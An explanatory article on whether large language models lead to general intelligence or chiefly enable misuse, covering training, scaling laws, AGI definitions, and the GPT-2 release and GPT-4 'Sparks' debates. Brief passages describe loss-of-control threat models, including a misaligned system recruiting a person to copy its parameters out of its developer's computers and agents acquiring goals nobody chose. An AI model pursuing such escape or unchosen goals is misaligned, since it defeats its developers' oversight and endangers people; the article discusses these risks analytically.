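# Large language models as a route to general intelligence or a source of misuse

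## Language models, general intelligence and misuse: terms and positions

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Some people regard them as steps toward general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and fear what such a system might do without anyone telling it to. Others regard the same models as tools and fear what criminals, terrorists or governments will do with them. The two sides often argue over the same model or incident, and part of their disagreement is about terms, since two people who speak of "dangerous AI" may have different systems, harms and culprits in mind.

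### From text prediction to agents

Language models are trained on trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. A token is the unit that a language model processes and predicts, roughly a word or part of one. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then looks up which token came next and computes a penalty, called the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one in two and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program then shifts the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next.

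The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that this stage, pretraining, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Pretraining produces a base model, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes as not yet suited to most practical uses. A base model may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since both patterns occur in the text it learned from.

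Developers change that with further training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second network. Much of a chatbot's politeness and much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests come from this preference training. For mathematics and programming, developers can use a more direct method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, an automatic checker runs the code or compares the final answer with the correct one, and successful attempts earn a reward. Developers also train models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and these models tend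 to do better on hard problems when given more computing time.

Training against a checker bears on the dispute about general intelligence because it rewards a model for correct answers, however it reaches them, rather than for writing what a person would have written next. The model still emits one token at a time, so "it only predicts the next word" accurately describes how it produces output but leaves out part of how it was trained. How much new ability the later stages of training add is unsettled. Van Duijn and colleagues list as an open question whether most knowledge comes from pretraining, with the rest of the process merely finding a good interface to it. Bengio and colleagues report that from January 2025 on, improvements came increasingly from the later stages and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from model size alone.

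An agent is a language model with tools and a task that takes many steps. van Duijn and colleagues write this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where the harness is ordinary code wrapped around the model. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program. The harness sends the model a description of the fault and a list of available tools. The model outputs a text request to use one of the tools, for example to open a certain file. The harness keeps a running record because the model has no memory between calls. It opens the file, adds the contents to the record, and calls the model again. The loop continues through edits and test runs until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

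This works without any change inside the network. It changes what the model can reach, and whoever writes and runs the harness decides which files, accounts and networks that includes. Developers usually test a model that might do damage in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems.

### The scaling law of 2020

The belief that such systems might grow into something much more capable owes a good deal to one set of measurements. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and recorded the average loss on text the models had not seen. Where neither data nor training time held the models back, the loss followed a simple formula:

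L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076, with Nc ≈ 8.8 × 10^13

Here L is the average loss per token, and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. Nc is a fitted constant whose value depends on how the researchers split text into tokens, and they attach no deeper meaning to it.

The formula gives a loss of about 2.83 for a model with 100 million parameters and about 2.38 for a model ten times as large. These losses correspond to the uncertainty of an even choice among about 17 tokens and about 11 tokens, respectively. Multiplying N by ten always multiplies L by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, so the loss falls by 16% whatever the starting size. Doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss by only 5%, and halving the loss would take a model roughly 9,000 times as large.

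These returns look poor, but the regularity of the trend impressed people. It held over six orders of magnitude in model size with no visible bend, so a laboratory could estimate what a much larger model would achieve before paying for it.

The formula itself is now history. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a laboratory with more computing power should spend most of it on larger models and comparatively little on more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, working with a model called Chinchilla, found that size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. van Duijn and colleagues trace the error to the earlier team's method, which extrapolated from training runs that had not finished. By the Chinchilla standard OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, had far too little to read. The Chinchilla formula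 also has a different shape:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

D is the number of training tokens, and 1.69 represents the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. Under this formula, a tenfold larger model cuts the middle term by more than half and does not change the other two, so the loss no longer falls by a fixed 16%. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that the trend had to flatten before the loss reached zero.

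### Why lower loss does not say which abilities appear

Loss is an average over every token in a test text, and most of those tokens are unremarkable. A model that gets slightly better at placing commas may show the same drop in loss as one that has begun to do arithmetic. The formula predicts the average loss but not where the improvement occurs.

Researchers disagree about how abruptly models improve. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", tasks on which models score no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and then clearly better. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might come from the scoring. For example, if an answer is ten tokens long and the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly from 50% to 90% as models grow, a test that credits only perfect answers will show a rise from 0.1% to 35%, which looks like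 a sudden new ability. This is a good objection to claims of sudden leaps, but it helps forecasters less. For many purposes only a perfect answer counts (a program with one wrong token may not run at all), and forecasters can't tell from the loss curve how large a model must be to become useful at a given task.

Larger models have occasionally done worse than smaller ones. In the hindsight neglect test, a model must judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking. In the prompt's worked examples, the good bets all won and the bad bets all lost, but in the test question the outcome went against the odds. According to van Duijn and colleagues, scores on this test fell from about chance to below chance as models grew, even though the models were getting better at predicting text.

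### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is a much bolder claim that some readers built on scaling laws, which are measurements. Its best-known statement is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote in response to GPT-3 in 2020. On this view, "intelligence is 'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences", on a scale nobody could yet reach. Networks given enough computing power would therefore keep getting more intelligent, without special machinery for reasoning or planning.

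Gwern's evidence was that GPT-3, 117 times the size of its predecessor, could learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, though nobody had designed it to. Gwern also proposes a mechanism. Early in training, a network memorises, because storing thousands of sums in a table is easier than encoding the procedure for addition. But the web contains too many sums for any table, so with enough data the easiest way to predict them all is to learn to add. Gwern suggests that the same pressure, applied to harder and more varied text, produces more general procedures.

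The essay acknowledges that this is a conjecture about why scaling works. Gwern called text prediction "Not the whole picture, but a big part" of general intelligence. The essay also concedes the weak point of any forecast from loss curves. GPT-3's scores on the standard tests gave no reason to expect what it could do, and Gwern asks, but does not answer, how anyone could predict which abilities will emerge and when.

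### General intelligence and superintelligence

Whether language models are a route to general intelligence depends partly on how the term is defined. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares rival definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines it as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Google DeepMind as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Leaked documents showed that OpenAI and Microsoft had also used a contractual definition, which tied the term to $100 billion in profits.

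Academic definitions use other criteria. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, with no reference to people. François Chollet defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills, because a developer can get high scores on known tasks with enough data and tuning. A model could plausibly meet OpenAI's definition but not Chollet's.

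Definitions of AGI that look alike can set different bars. Bengio and colleagues require human performance or better on "all or almost all" cognitive tasks, while DeepMind's definition requires it on most. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use a more specific comparison in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind plan for a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A statement that AGI has arrived, or is ten years off, therefore means little unless the speaker says which definition they are using.

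Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose dropping the word "intelligence" from evaluation. They found that the models that lead on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test abstract reasoning, are not reliably the ones that users prefer or that do best on practical tasks. They propose measuring generality instead, by scoring a model from 0 to 1 on each task and taking the expected score over the whole range of tasks it might be given, with attention to how success declines as tasks get harder. This avoids any claim about a hidden trait, but it doesn't settle the old dispute over which tasks belong in the range, which is the subject of most disagreements about AGI.

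Superintelligence has a more settled meaning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter of late 2025 that calls for a prohibition on building it, describes it as systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The usual account of how AGI would become superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

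### Misuse, loss of control, uplift and marginal risk

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the use must go against the developer's intent. This condition suits a company that wants to keep hackers out, but it excludes a government or company that builds a model in order to harm people. The broader definition is better for comparing dangers.

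Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts in ways no person intended and that people cannot readily stop. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for extreme cases, in which regaining control is very difficult or impossible. They say such a case requires a system that is able to undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and has been deployed with the access to do so. A related term, misalignment, refers to a cause of such harm, a system's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend. A misaligned model may still do no harm if it runs in a well-built sandbox.

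Misuse and loss of control can overlap. A person might deliberately set an AI system free, in which case the loss of control begins as misuse. Shah and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it copy its parameters out of the company's computers.

Uplift, a term used in measuring misuse, is how much better people do a harmful task with an AI system than without it. In a typical study, researchers give one group an AI model and another only the internet, set both the same task, and compare their results. If 30% of the first group succeeded and 20% of the second, the uplift would be ten percentage points.

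Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow, and it can be small even when uplift is large. Suppose a new model helps novices far more than a search engine does, but an equally helpful open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, has been available for months. Releasing the new model then adds little risk. The estimate depends on the baseline. If each developer compares its new model only with the last one on the market, every step may look harmless while the total risk climbs, so a claim of low marginal risk needs to include the baseline date and tools.

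### Two questions and the positions they produce

One question about language models is how capable they will become. Another is whether, when one does harm, a person intended the harm or the system pursued something no one had asked for. People who argue about AI risk often answer one of these questions when their opponent has raised the other. A model can write a convincing fraudulent email without being anywhere near general intelligence, so evidence of misuse is not evidence for or against the scaling hypothesis. Similarly, proving a theorem demonstrates a model's capability but doesn't show whether it would resist instructions.

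Crossing the two questions gives four familiar positions, and a fifth group needs a row of its own.

| Are language models a route to general intelligence? | Where does the main danger lie? | A holder of the view |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | In the AI system itself | Daniel Kokotajlo |
| Yes | In misuse | Leopold Aschenbrenner, with reservations |
| No | In misuse | Gary Marcus |
| No | The danger is overstated | Yann LeCun |
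| No, but another kind of AI will be | In that other kind of AI | Steven Byrnes |

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, coding agents descended from today's language models take over AI research, and their successors acquire goals that nobody chose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar but conditional position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, but this does not imply that language models will become superintelligent.

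Few people hold the second position in a pure form. Aschenbrenner, also once at OpenAI, extended the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) and called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. He considers controlling superhuman systems an unsolved but solvable problem, and he stresses the danger that an authoritarian state will steal the technology or develop it first. Hendrycks and colleagues also stress rogue actors and conflict between great powers, but they do not rank misuse above loss of control.

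Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that language models are too unreliable to lead to general intelligence. In a 2023 essay titled *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he wrote that mediocre AI in the hands of criminals and propagandists is reason enough for alarm. LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, agrees with Marcus that language models are not the road to human-level AI but thinks claims that AI threatens humanity's existence are badly exaggerated. Byrnes, a safety researcher, expects dangerous general intelligence to come from future systems whose learning is more like a brain's, so a plateau in language models would not reassure him.

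Some well-known writers do not fit the table. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) expects capabilities to keep improving quickly, so its writers do not belong with the sceptics about progress, where readers of the earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* sometimes put two of them. Their own grid plots how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society against how seriously that person takes the bottlenecks, such as regulation and slow-moving organisations, between a capable model and its effects. They place many AI company leaders and some of the industry's harshest critics in the same corner, since both groups assume that a sufficiently capable system would overcome the bottlenecks. Any table based only on capability and intent omits how much these bottlenecks slow a capability's effects.

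Many people also worry about both dangers. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discusses AI systems that escape human control separately from people who use AI for destruction or to seize power. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle that would stop current kinds of AI systems from exceeding human level, and they plan for misuse and misalignment together. Their defences against the two overlap, because monitoring and limits on access can stop a hostile user and can also contain a model that its developers no longer trust.

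Defences against misalignment and misuse may conflict. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that AGI would carry a risk of catastrophe even if it were aligned, because people could misuse it. They hold that alignment methods need not, in principle, make misuse easier, but that many current ones plausibly do.

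## GPT-2, withheld for fear of misuse in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release it. Most research groups at the time published their trained models for anyone to download. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported that the model had learned to do tasks no one had trained it for, and that OpenAI feared people would misuse it. The arguments that followed were mostly about either the model's abilities or the risk of misuse, and evidence about its abilities often had little bearing on that risk.

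### What OpenAI announced

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. To keep out junk, the company used only pages whose links on the forum Reddit had earned at least three points from other users.

The main results were "zero-shot" scores, meaning GPT-2 had not been trained on examples of the task being tested. One test used Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that common sense resolves. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out which object is too big. GPT-2 chose correctly 70.7% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the previous record, more than 92% for people, and 50% for guessing between two candidates. Another test, LAMBADA, requires predicting the last word of a passage, which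 is hard to do without following the whole passage. GPT-2 scored 63.2%, compared with 59.2% for the previous record and above 95% for people. The gain looks much larger when measured by the probability the model gave to the right word. By that measure, the previous record was equivalent to choosing evenly among 99 words, GPT-2's result to choosing among about nine, and human performance to choosing among one or two.

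In the accompanying technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) wrote that they wanted to replace "narrow experts" with "competent generalists". They tested GPT-2 on tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. To get a summary, they gave it an article followed by "TL;DR:", which people on the web write before a short version. To get answers, they gave it a passage and some earlier questions and answers, and let it continue. On one such reading test, without having seen any of the test's training examples, it scored 55 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, while people score about 89. OpenAI expected such scores to rise with more data and computing power.

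The company openly acknowledged that the model sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason or described fires burning under water. About half its samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, but it could do badly on technical topics. The sample that most newspapers quoted, a report on English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, was the best of ten attempts.

OpenAI then listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing. It released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the dataset, the training code and the larger models. All four uses involve people misusing the model, and OpenAI did not mention a model acting on its own in the post, although the company was founded to build general intelligence safely. It called the decision an experiment, admitted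 that it might be wrong, and expected other researchers to reproduce the model.

GPT-2 drew both interest and fear because it would continue almost any text in the same style. It could attempt a summary or a translation, and just as readily a fake news story.

### Alexander's argument from prediction

Four days later Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, discussed the first piece of news in *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019). He starts from a theory of the brain as a prediction machine. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next, and it builds a model of the world to improve those predictions. For example, someone who hears chirping and forms the concept of a bird can also predict a small winged animal nearby.

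Alexander thinks that predicting text works in the same way, since it is hard to predict what people write about the world without modelling the world. Given one sentence about Legolas and Gimli charging some orcs, GPT-2 wrote a battle that included Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring, none of them in the prompt. It also got details wrong, placing Gimli in the middle of the fighting but saying he had not taken part, and including two Rings. To Alexander this reads like a dream, and one explanation he offers is that a sleeping brain and GPT-2 are both prediction machines that perform worse than a waking mind.

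The next day he published "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence", in answer to a machine learning researcher who had called the model a brute-force pattern matcher that blends the internet into slurry. Alexander replied that people do this too. A careless plagiarist copies a sentence about mitochondria word for word, a more careful one changes some words, and a better one rebuilds the sentence. If a writer keeps only the idea and expresses it in a new way, nobody calls it plagiarism. On this account, GPT-2 had extracted the concept of a fantasy battle from a huge number of examples and used it to write a new battle. Human authors do the same, but break their sources down more finely. If the difference is only one of degree, a larger model trained on more text is a step toward general intelligence.

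Alexander's argument has two weaknesses. He concedes that the brain does more than predict, and whatever else it does might be what GPT-2 lacked. The ladder of plagiarists also assumes the point in dispute. A system that had learned to rebuild sentences very flexibly could produce the battle scene without having reached the last rung, and it would probably also get wrong who fought and how many Rings there were, as GPT-2 did. The zero-shot results are better evidence for Alexander than the stories are, because no one had set out to teach the model to summarise.

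*Implications of GPT-2*, a post on an AI safety forum, went further. It imagined a later version that could take one side of a conversation undetected, and proposed using it to simulate a whole group of safety researchers. It called such a model "a source of superintelligence" that need not pursue goals of its own. A March 2019 blog post, *GPT-2: What Does It Mean?*, treated the model purely as a tool. It summarised Alexander as extrapolating in a straight line from GPT-2 to general intelligence, and objected that the model has no interests and takes no part in society. The post called the AI "a prosthesis" because whatever the AI writes will be what some person wanted others to read.

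### Marcus's reply

Gary Marcus (2020) answered the claim about intelligence in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in the online magazine The Gradient. He treats GPT-2 as an experiment in an old dispute. Followers of John Locke hold that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience, while nativists, including Marcus, think it needs built-in structure for things such as objects, space and time. GPT-2 had almost no built-in structure and was trained on an enormous amount of text, so it was a fair test of Locke's view.

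Marcus acknowledges that GPT-2's sentences were nearly always grammatical, that it kept to the topic and characters it was given, and that it handled typing errors well. It completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", although nobody had given it a table of cities and languages.

The pattern did not hold for less famous places. The model continued the same sentence with Creole for someone from Mykonos, Spanish for someone from Cleveland and English for someone from Hamburg. For a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and adding another, it gave a total of five. It gave a total of 24 cookies for four plates with one cookie each. Given that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, its output was that A is bigger than B. Its answers also changed from one attempt to the next. Its accuracy was about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus presented in December 2019.

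Marcus's diagnosis was that "prediction does not equal understanding". GPT-2 correctly predicted that a number should follow "the total number is", but it did not keep track of the trophies. He was replying to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had told *The New Yorker* that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus objected that people understand sentences they failed to predict. Few in Shakespeare's audience, for example, expected him to compare someone to a summer's day, but they still understood him.

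That example shows that understanding does not require perfect prediction, but Sutskever had claimed that perfect prediction would be enough for understanding. GPT-2's mistake about the trophies does not refute that claim either, since a perfect predictor would have written "three". The errors do show how far GPT-2 was from the machine he described. Whether more data and computing would close the gap was an empirical question, and Marcus's conclusion that it was time to invest in different approaches has held up less well than his examples. In 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had already reported that a language model trained further on similar puzzles scored above 90% on Winograd schemas. In June 2022, Alexander went back to Marcus's list and found that GPT-3, a larger model of much the same design, got most of it right. Current models answer such sums correctly.

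Passing the old tests does not prove that the models now do what people do. Alexander's second answer is that even if they work differently, that does not settle what they are capable of. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), he imagines alien archaeologists who arrive long after a language model has killed everyone. They decide that it never showed true intelligence and was only matching patterns from the lives of Caesar and Alexander the Great.

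### The quarrel over the release

The decision to withhold GPT-2 set off a separate quarrel, much of it among people who had no strong view about general intelligence. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of reproducing the model. He assumed it would take 80 graphics processors for a month. A rented server with eight of them cost about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost roughly $50,000, and trial and error might double that.

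A cost of $100,000 would stop a hobbyist but not a government that wanted to swing an election, which Howard thought was the most likely misuse. Withholding the model would give everyone a couple of months to prepare, but it would also leave the targets of disinformation with no tool to study or build defences from. Howard was sure that someone would use such models maliciously, but he wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release this one.

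The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model but criticized how it had done so. OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model before academics could, and had published a bulleted list of dangers instead of a risk assessment. The EFF also rejected OpenAI's use of "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for telling a vendor about a flaw, waiting for a fix and then publishing. No vendor could fix the problem of convincing fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

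The Gradient published arguments for and against withholding GPT-2. Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, separates destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. A public that knows about Photoshop is much harder to fool with a doctored photograph, whereas knowing about a bomb protects nobody from it. Zhang therefore argues that deceptive tools should be as widely known as possible, perhaps after a short delay. Zhang also considers GPT-2 too incoherent for anyone to misuse directly. In the unicorn story, the animals are named for their single horn but have four horns in the next sentence.

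In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, Eric Zelikman (2019) replied that much online manipulation does not need text that stays coherent over a page. He worried most about astroturfing, the faking of grass-roots support. When the US communications regulator invited comments on net neutrality, fake submissions were easy to spot because they followed nearly the same template. A language model could write each one differently at almost no cost. Zelikman conceded that the actors with the most to gain could build their own model, and he expected a public copy within months. He still valued the precedent of withholding the model, because the field could practise on a case where little was at stake.

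Zelikman's point holds up better than Zhang's on this, and it explains why errors that matter in a debate about intelligence may be less important in one about misuse. A propagandist needs only readers who skim, and Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, lists contradictions in GPT-2's samples that such readers would miss. In one, unicorns originated when a human met a unicorn.

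### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI made a partial concession to its critics. It announced that it would publish the models in order of size, with time to study each, and would share the larger ones with research partners under a legal agreement. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain measured how believable the text was. In their last study, software generated 300 news stories from each of three models and removed stray advertisements, with no human selection. People recruited online each read one story and rated its clarity, accuracy and believability, which the researchers combined into a score.

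| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not in the study |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. OpenAI's full report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), adds that many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

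OpenAI drew opposite lessons from the Cornell work in August and November. In August it cited an earlier study, in which a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. In that study, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, and OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious. In November it became more inclined to release the largest model because that model's credibility score was only slightly higher than that of the model it had published eleven weeks before (6.91 compared with 6.72). The November comparison estimates the marginal risk of releasing the largest model, which is low partly because OpenAI had already released the smaller one.

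Other partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing, including white supremacist manifestos and speeches by the leader of Islamic State. The outputs soon took on the vocabulary and themes of each source. A detector that had worked adequately on ordinary GPT-2 text recognised few of these outputs. This showed that extremists could adapt the model, but the researchers did not claim that any had.

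By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type more than five times as large. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Solaiman and colleagues admit that obscurity was no longer a defence once OpenAI had described the model and released the smaller ones. OpenAI published the full version in November, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

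Staged release has since worked less smoothly elsewhere. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but the parameters leaked twelve days later. The cost barrier that Howard calculated has also nearly disappeared. A 2025 project by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is titled "The Best ChatGPT That $100 Can Buy".

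### What "no strong evidence of misuse" can show

The value of that finding depends on whether OpenAI would have noticed any misuse. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible offenders into unskilled amateurs, people able to program a tool such as a spam generator, and well-funded groups such as state propagandists. They then watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising harassment. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly after the first headlines and less by mid-May. Those people showed little understanding of the technology, and the researchers found no sign that they were writing code.

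This is decent evidence about amateurs, who organise in the open, but nearly worthless as evidence about state agencies, which have the most use for cheap propaganda and do not plan it on public message boards. Solaiman and colleagues make the same reservation and mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

Trying to detect machine-written text would not have helped much. OpenAI's best detector was right about 95% of the time on a test set split evenly between human and machine writing. Suppose a website receives a million comments, 1% of them written by a machine, and the detector is right 95% of the time about each kind. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes but also flags 49,500 comments by real people, so about five out of six flags are wrong. OpenAI said practical use would probably require accuracy of 99.9% or more. Fine-tuning made detection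 harder. After researchers adapted GPT-2 to Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simpler detector dropped from about 84% to 76%.

In late October 2019, days before the full release, a Harvard student named Max Weiss used GPT-2 to write about a thousand comments and submitted them to a US government website seeking public comments on a Medicaid proposal. The site accepted them, and people Weiss asked to distinguish them from real comments did no better than chance. He concluded in the title of his paper that bot submissions "Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions". Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments. A less scrupulous person could have done the same without OpenAI's monitoring detecting it.

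Timing limits the finding too. OpenAI withheld the largest model from February until November, so the nine months of monitoring covered the smaller versions, and the 774-million-parameter version for only the last eleven weeks. The copy from Brown was also public for about eleven weeks. The finding therefore does not show that the largest model was safe to release in February, or that the delay prevented any misuse.

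GPT-2 may also have been too weak to be worth misusing. Solaiman and colleagues found it hard to make it produce consistently convincing messages without a person checking them, and a spammer who must read every message saves little work by having a machine write them. They expected the danger to grow once someone offered better text through an interface that needed no programming. If so, the fact that little misuse was seen in 2019 is a poor guide to later models. In 2026, Yann LeCun was still describing the warnings that began with GPT-2 as hype. That same year Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, also held back a language model for fear of misuse.

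## GPT-4 and the claim of "sparks" of general intelligence in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, four years after withholding GPT-2, along with a long account of the new model's dangers. Eight days later, Microsoft researchers who had tested GPT-4 for months before its release published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck and colleagues, 2023). They thought GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of general intelligence, while OpenAI wrote mostly about the harm people could do with it. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, and later models outdo it on practically every task it was known for.

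### Unicorns, eggs and job interviews

The Microsoft team took its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994. The psychologists described intelligence as a very general ability that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning quickly from experience. The definition sets no threshold, so a system can have some of these abilities and lack others.

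Standard benchmarks were of little use, as Sébastien Bubeck, who led the team, explained on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). Google had hidden a code in the files of BIG-bench, a large collection of test questions, to check whether a model had seen them. GPT-4 could reproduce the code, so it had probably trained on the questions too, and a high score on them would be weak evidence of its ability.

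The researchers made up tasks that they thought nobody had put online. Bubeck, whose three-year-old daughter loved unicorns, asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code. GPT-4 wrote a list of shapes and coordinates that produced a crude but recognisable animal with a horn, a tail and legs. The researchers then deleted the lines that drew the horn, altered the rest of the code and asked GPT-4 to put the horn back. It put the horn on the head, which it could do only by working out the head's position from the coordinates. Bubeck concluded that the model "really understood something".

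Another task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 proposed laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in three rows of three, resting the laptop on the eggs, and putting the bottle and then the nail on top. The older model behind ChatGPT had proposed balancing the eggs on the nail. GPT-4's answer took account of weight and shape, although the prompt mentioned neither. The puzzle became famous and is now useless as a test because the solution is widely available online.

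GPT-4 also passed mock interviews for software engineers, and on the one modelled on Amazon's it outscored every human user of the website hosting the test. Bubeck warned against concluding that Amazon could hire it. GPT-4 kept no memory between sessions, and interviews don't test for this because people normally remember their work from one day to the next.

The team admitted several weaknesses besides this lack of memory, including poor planning. For example, changing one digit in 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 to make the total 594 requires trying several digits before finding that 3 × 7 must become 3 × 9. GPT-4 produced its answer one token at a time, so on such puzzles it named a digit more or less at random, and when the digit was wrong, it kept making errors to justify the choice. It also made up facts, and gave the wrong gate when asked where the McDonald's at Seattle's airport was.

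Developers have since addressed some of these limitations. Models trained to write out long chains of steps can try an option and drop it before they answer, which the digit puzzle requires. Many chatbots can also save notes between sessions, though Bubeck wanted more than that. He said GPT-4 would deserve the full title of AGI if it had memory and if users could easily teach it new concepts. He thought an unambiguous demonstration would be new knowledge, such as a proof of a theorem that no human knew how to prove, and he wondered how people would react if a future model proved the Riemann hypothesis. A proof made with AI came in November 2026, by which time some people were claiming that general intelligence had arrived.

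Bubeck's explanation of GPT-4 resembles Gwern's scaling hypothesis. He suggested that the training data was so varied that intelligence was the only structure that could unify it. He called this a reasonable hypothesis that might take decades to check, and offered a small experiment in its favour. His group trained one network on systems of linear equations with three variables, and another on the same equations plus Wikipedia. The first could solve only three-variable systems, while the second could also solve systems with four or five variables. The result is striking, but it shows only that varied text helped a network with school algebra, which is far from showing where intelligence comes from.

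### Objections to the Microsoft paper

The researchers conceded in their introduction that the tests were informal. They chose the prompts and usually judged the answers themselves, and the unicorn test had no scoring rule or comparison group. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told *The New York Times* that big companies were turning research papers into publicity. Microsoft also had a financial stake in OpenAI, having invested $13 billion in it, according to WinBuzzer (2023). However, its head of research, Peter Lee, said his initial scepticism about GPT-4 had turned into "frustration, annoyance, maybe even fear", which does not seem promotional.

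Outsiders could not repeat the experiments because the team had used an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI trained further before releasing it. Bubeck said in a talk that month that the model's unicorns had got worse as OpenAI trained it to be safer. Asking the public model for a unicorn could therefore neither confirm nor refute the paper.

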